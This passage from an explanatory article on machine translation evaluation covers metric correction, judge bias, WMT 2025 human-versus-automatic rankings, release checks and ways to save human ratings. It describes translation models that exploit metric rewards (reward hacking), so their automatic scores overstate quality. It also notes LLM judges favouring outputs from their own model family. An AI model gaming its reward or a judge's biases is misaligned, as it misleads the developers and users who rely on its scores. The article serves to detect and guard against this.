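The team found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 competition. A rise in COMET or xCOMET is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on MetricX translates better. An evaluator with different training data is more useful, though it may still be inaccurate.

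### MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, that needs no new human ratings:

1. Collect translations from one or more systems that did not use the interfering metric, here COMET.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics. The team used chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a small regression model, in this case a random forest, to predict the COMET score of a translation from its other scores.
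4. Score the translations of the affected system with the other metrics.
5. Replace their COMET scores with the predicted ones.

For example, a translation chosen by COMET might have a COMET score of 0.90. If ordinary translations with similar scores on the other four metrics average 0.86 on COMET, its adjusted score is about 0.86.

The team tested the method on 11 language pairs from WMT's 2024 competition, where Tower-v2 had used COMET for MBR decoding. They measured how well each evaluator ranked Tower-v2 against the other systems, using WMT's soft pairwise accuracy. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

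| Evaluator | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust has almost no advantage over uncorrected COMET across all systems, and a small one among strong systems. One variant reached 0.8656 by learning from the other competitors' translations and using only metrics that compare against a reference translation. It was the best of 18 variants tested on the same data, so part of its lead may be luck.

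Switching from COMET to xCOMET or MetricX would not have helped, even though COMET had selected the translations. chrF was even worse, scoring 0.4556. An evaluator whose results were always completely uncertain would score at least 0.5 on this measure, so chrF was often wrong with high confidence. COMET-based selection moves the wording away from the references, which is probably why chrF ranked Tower-v2 too low. A fall in chrF is therefore a reason to check the translations, but not enough reason to reject a model.

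MintAdjust relies on metrics whose scores the same interference has partly inflated. It can also remove a real improvement that only COMET detects. Its tests covered only one interfering metric and only MBR decoding, so a developer who uses it after reinforcement learning should treat the adjusted score as one signal among several.

### Judges and their own model family

An LLM judge avoids some of the flaws that trained metrics share, but it may overrate text from related models. Pombal et al. cite 2024 studies by Panickssery et al. and Verga et al. in which LLM judges tended to favour outputs from their own model family, and a study by Agrawal et al. that found the same tendency in translation. Verga et al. suggest using several judges from different families.

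If Gemini wrote the synthetic training data, even a policy from another company may have picked up Gemini's style, and a Gemini judge may reward that style. The final judge should therefore come from a different developer than the policy, the reward and the model that wrote the training data. Cohere followed part of this advice in *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes its translation model. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge accuracy and fluency separately, without references, because xCOMET and MetricX no longer matched human ratings well.

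The judge also has to work well in the target language. In Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A scored the human reference translations. Command A, which its developers had not optimised for Icelandic or Estonian, scored the Icelandic references 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did and the Estonian ones 12 points lower. Human annotators ranked the Icelandic references well above every machine translation, so Command A probably scored them too low.

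### Human and automatic rankings at WMT

The same competition offers the largest recent comparison of automatic and human rankings. The organisers combined five evaluators into an automatic ranking: GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges with the GEMBA prompt, plus MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, which have little data, they used only chrF++. People then rated about 18 or more systems in each of 16 language pairs.

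Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, came first automatically in every pair but Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it using GRPO with a larger xCOMET and the GEMBA prompt on DeepSeek-V3 as rewards, so its reward was closely related to the ranking. Here are some of its human scores out of 100. A range of places means that significance tests could not separate the systems in it, and the human reference counts as an entry:

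| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best machine translation | Place in human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

A small model trained on metrics came close to the world's best systems for Italian, Czech and Chinese, so the training may well have worked. It was also the best small open model in ten language pairs. But the automatic ranking overstated its lead everywhere and did not reveal a complete failure in Egyptian Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the automatic ranking only for Bhojpuri, but human evaluators placed it in the top group for 14 language pairs.

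Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the metric rewards may explain the discrepancy, and they saw similar drops for other systems that used metrics for training or for choosing outputs. However, nobody rated a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without those rewards, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Cohere tuned a version of Command A, called CommandA-WMT, on preferences for the competition and ran it with MBR decoding. In Egyptian Arabic, its automatic rank was 4.1, compared with 8.6 for the ordinary Command A (lower is better), but people gave it 34.6 points and the ordinary version 74.0. In Italian, people gave the tuned version 75.5 and the ordinary version 73.2. The same changes therefore appear to have slightly improved the Italian translations and seriously damaged the Egyptian Arabic ones.

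Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and human raters gave less than 4 points to each of the four systems with the best automatic ranks for Egyptian. Naming the target language in the prompt for the two LLM judges did not fix the combined ranking.

The same pattern had appeared in 2024. Pombal and colleagues note that Tower-v2 with COMET-based decoding came first in the automatic rankings for all the language pairs they studied, but not in the human rankings. For the 2026 competition, WMT planned to stop using automatic scores to exclude weak systems from human evaluation, apart from obvious outliers.

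### An acceptance procedure

Before releasing a trained policy, a developer can run a series of checks that starts with the cheapest. Each one compares the policy with the SFT model it started from, separately for every translation direction. The thresholds are suggestions:

| Check | Investigate or hold back the model if |
|---|---|
| Language, script and length | More outputs than before are in the wrong language or script, or have an unusual length |
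| chrF with trusted references | It falls by more than 2 or 3 points |
| Names and numbers | The share translated correctly falls |
| LLM judge from an unrelated developer | The score falls in any direction |
| Blind human MQM | The result leaves a serious loss of quality plausible |

The test texts should be new and difficult. Texts that the developer used to choose a checkpoint don't count as new. For *North Small Translate*, Cohere used WMT's 2026 test set because it was released after the model was finished. Cohere describes the older WMT24++ as significantly easier and mostly solved by the best systems, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model translates hard texts well.

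To interpret the language check, the developer needs the false-alarm rate measured on human translations before training. WMT's organisers used the program fastText and flagged a system if more than 10% of its outputs appeared to be in the wrong language. The program often mistook Serbian in Latin letters for Croatian or Bosnian, but recognised the same texts once the organisers converted them to Cyrillic. Counting letters is a more reliable way to detect script errors. When the task required Cyrillic, one system wrote 100% of its words in Latin letters and another wrote 95.7%.

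An independent QE metric can help detect copying. Kocmi and colleagues found that CometKiwi averaged 0.55 for human references and 0.23 for untranslated copies of the source. But the score alone can't distinguish copying from other errors. A text that began with half of the source and ended with half of the reference scored 0.38, as did the first half of the reference alone.

chrF serves as an alarm here. The references themselves may be worse than the policy's translations, since human references reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs in the 2025 competition that had them. If chrF falls while the judge's score rises, someone who knows the language should read the segments with the largest disagreement.

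To check names, the developer can list the people, places and organisations in a few hundred test sentences with their accepted forms in the target language, then count how often each model uses an accepted form. A program can compare numbers directly, allowing for different date and decimal formats. Names deserve a separate check because average scores can improve while errors in names become more common, as TranslateGemma's problem with Japanese names shows.

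Results for every translation direction matter because a good average can hide a collapse, as it would have with the judge-trained policy that answered in English. But testing many directions also produces false alarms: if nothing has changed in 30 directions, a one-sided test at the 5% level will still, on average, flag one or two as worse. A small fall in one direction is therefore a reason to test again on new texts, though a fall from 74 to 35 is large enough to accept without further testing.

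Human evaluation comes last because it costs the most. Professional translators should mark errors without knowing which model wrote which translation, and the same person should rate both translations of a segment. The choice of raters can change the conclusions. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's 2020 ratings with MQM ratings by professionals, the ranking of automatic metrics changed completely. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) is about a related method in which people evaluate several translations at once, and WMT planned an evaluation of this kind for 2026.

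The instructions need as much care as the choice of raters. In WMT's 2025 Serbian task, some annotators marked every word as an error because it was in Latin script, but scored such segments anywhere from 10 to 90. They also left some nonexistent words unmarked. A developer should decide beforehand how raters treat the wrong script or dialect, and have them all rate one common set of segments to measure how well they agree. In WMT's English-to-Chinese task, 39 annotators who rated the same set had an average correlation of only 0.23.

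MQM also gives no credit for excellent phrasing. A researcher re-examined 40 of the Serbian documents, marking unusually natural, idiomatic passages as well as errors. GemTrans, which ranked in the middle, had the most idiomatic text (5.7% of its words, compared with 4.2% for the human translation) but also many errors. If style matters, raters can also say which translation they prefer overall. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different human protocols and metrics ranked the same systems inconsistently, so the developer should choose the deciding measure before seeing the results.

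### Using automatic scores to reduce human ratings

Automatic scores can make a human evaluation cheaper without replacing it. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to the comparison of translation systems. People rate both systems' translations of a random sample of $L$ segments, and a metric scores these and another $U$ segments. The estimate of the new model's lead over the old one is

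$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{H} + \lambda\left(\bar{M}_U - \bar{M}_L\right)$$

where $\bar{H}$ is its average lead in the human ratings, $\bar{M}_L$ is its average lead on the metric in the same segments, and $\bar{M}_U$ is its lead on the metric in the unrated segments. The factor $\lambda$ converts metric points into human points and depends on how closely the two go together.

Suppose the new model leads by 2.0 points in the human ratings. On COMET it leads by 0.030 in the rated segments but only 0.020 in the unrated ones, which suggests the rated sample happened to suit it. With $\lambda = 40$, the corrected lead is 2.0 + 40 × (0.020 − 0.030) = 1.6 points.

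A biased metric does not bias this estimate when $\lambda$ is fixed in advance. Because the rated segments are a random sample, any inflation of the new model's scores raises both metric averages by the same amount in expectation and cancels out. In principle, a developer could use the same metric that served as the reward. But if the policy has exploited it, the metric's scores will probably follow human judgement less closely, and the developer will save fewer human ratings by using it.

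The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the human and metric score differences across segments. If $n$ segments would be enough with human ratings alone, the same precision requires

$$L = n\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{U}{L+U}\right)$$

When unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, the saving in human ratings is close to $\rho^2$. Gao and colleagues call its average over pairs of systems the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means that people need to rate about 40% fewer segments.

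To plan a test, suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 15 points across segments, human ratings alone require

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 15^2}{2^2} \approx 441$$

The standard deviation is an assumption here, and a pilot with about 50 segments would give a rough value. With a large supply of unrated segments, the numbers become:

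| Correlation $\rho$ | Saving | Segments to rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 441 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 402 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 331 |
| 0.63 | 40% | 265 |

With only 2,000 unrated segments, the last figure rises to about 287. Annotators in WMT's English-to-Estonian task took about 90 seconds per segment, so rating two models would take about 22 hours on 441 segments and about 13 hours on 265. Those annotators used ESA, which is simpler than MQM, so MQM may take longer.

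Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets by hiding most of the human ratings and checking the estimates against the full set. Intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time when they were based on GEMBA scores alone. Combining GEMBA scores with human ratings brought the rate close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone.

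Having people rate both systems on the same segments also reduces the number of segments they need to rate. Using different segments for each system increased the variance of comparisons based only on human ratings by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. With a 181% increase, a developer would need almost three times as many segments for the same precision.

The usual significance test can produce too many false positives when the rated sample is small, so the team recommends a permutation test then. This test repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and counts how often chance produces a lead as large as the observed one. The method also assumes that segments are independent, so a developer who tests whole documents should sample and analyse documents instead of treating their sentences as separate evidence.
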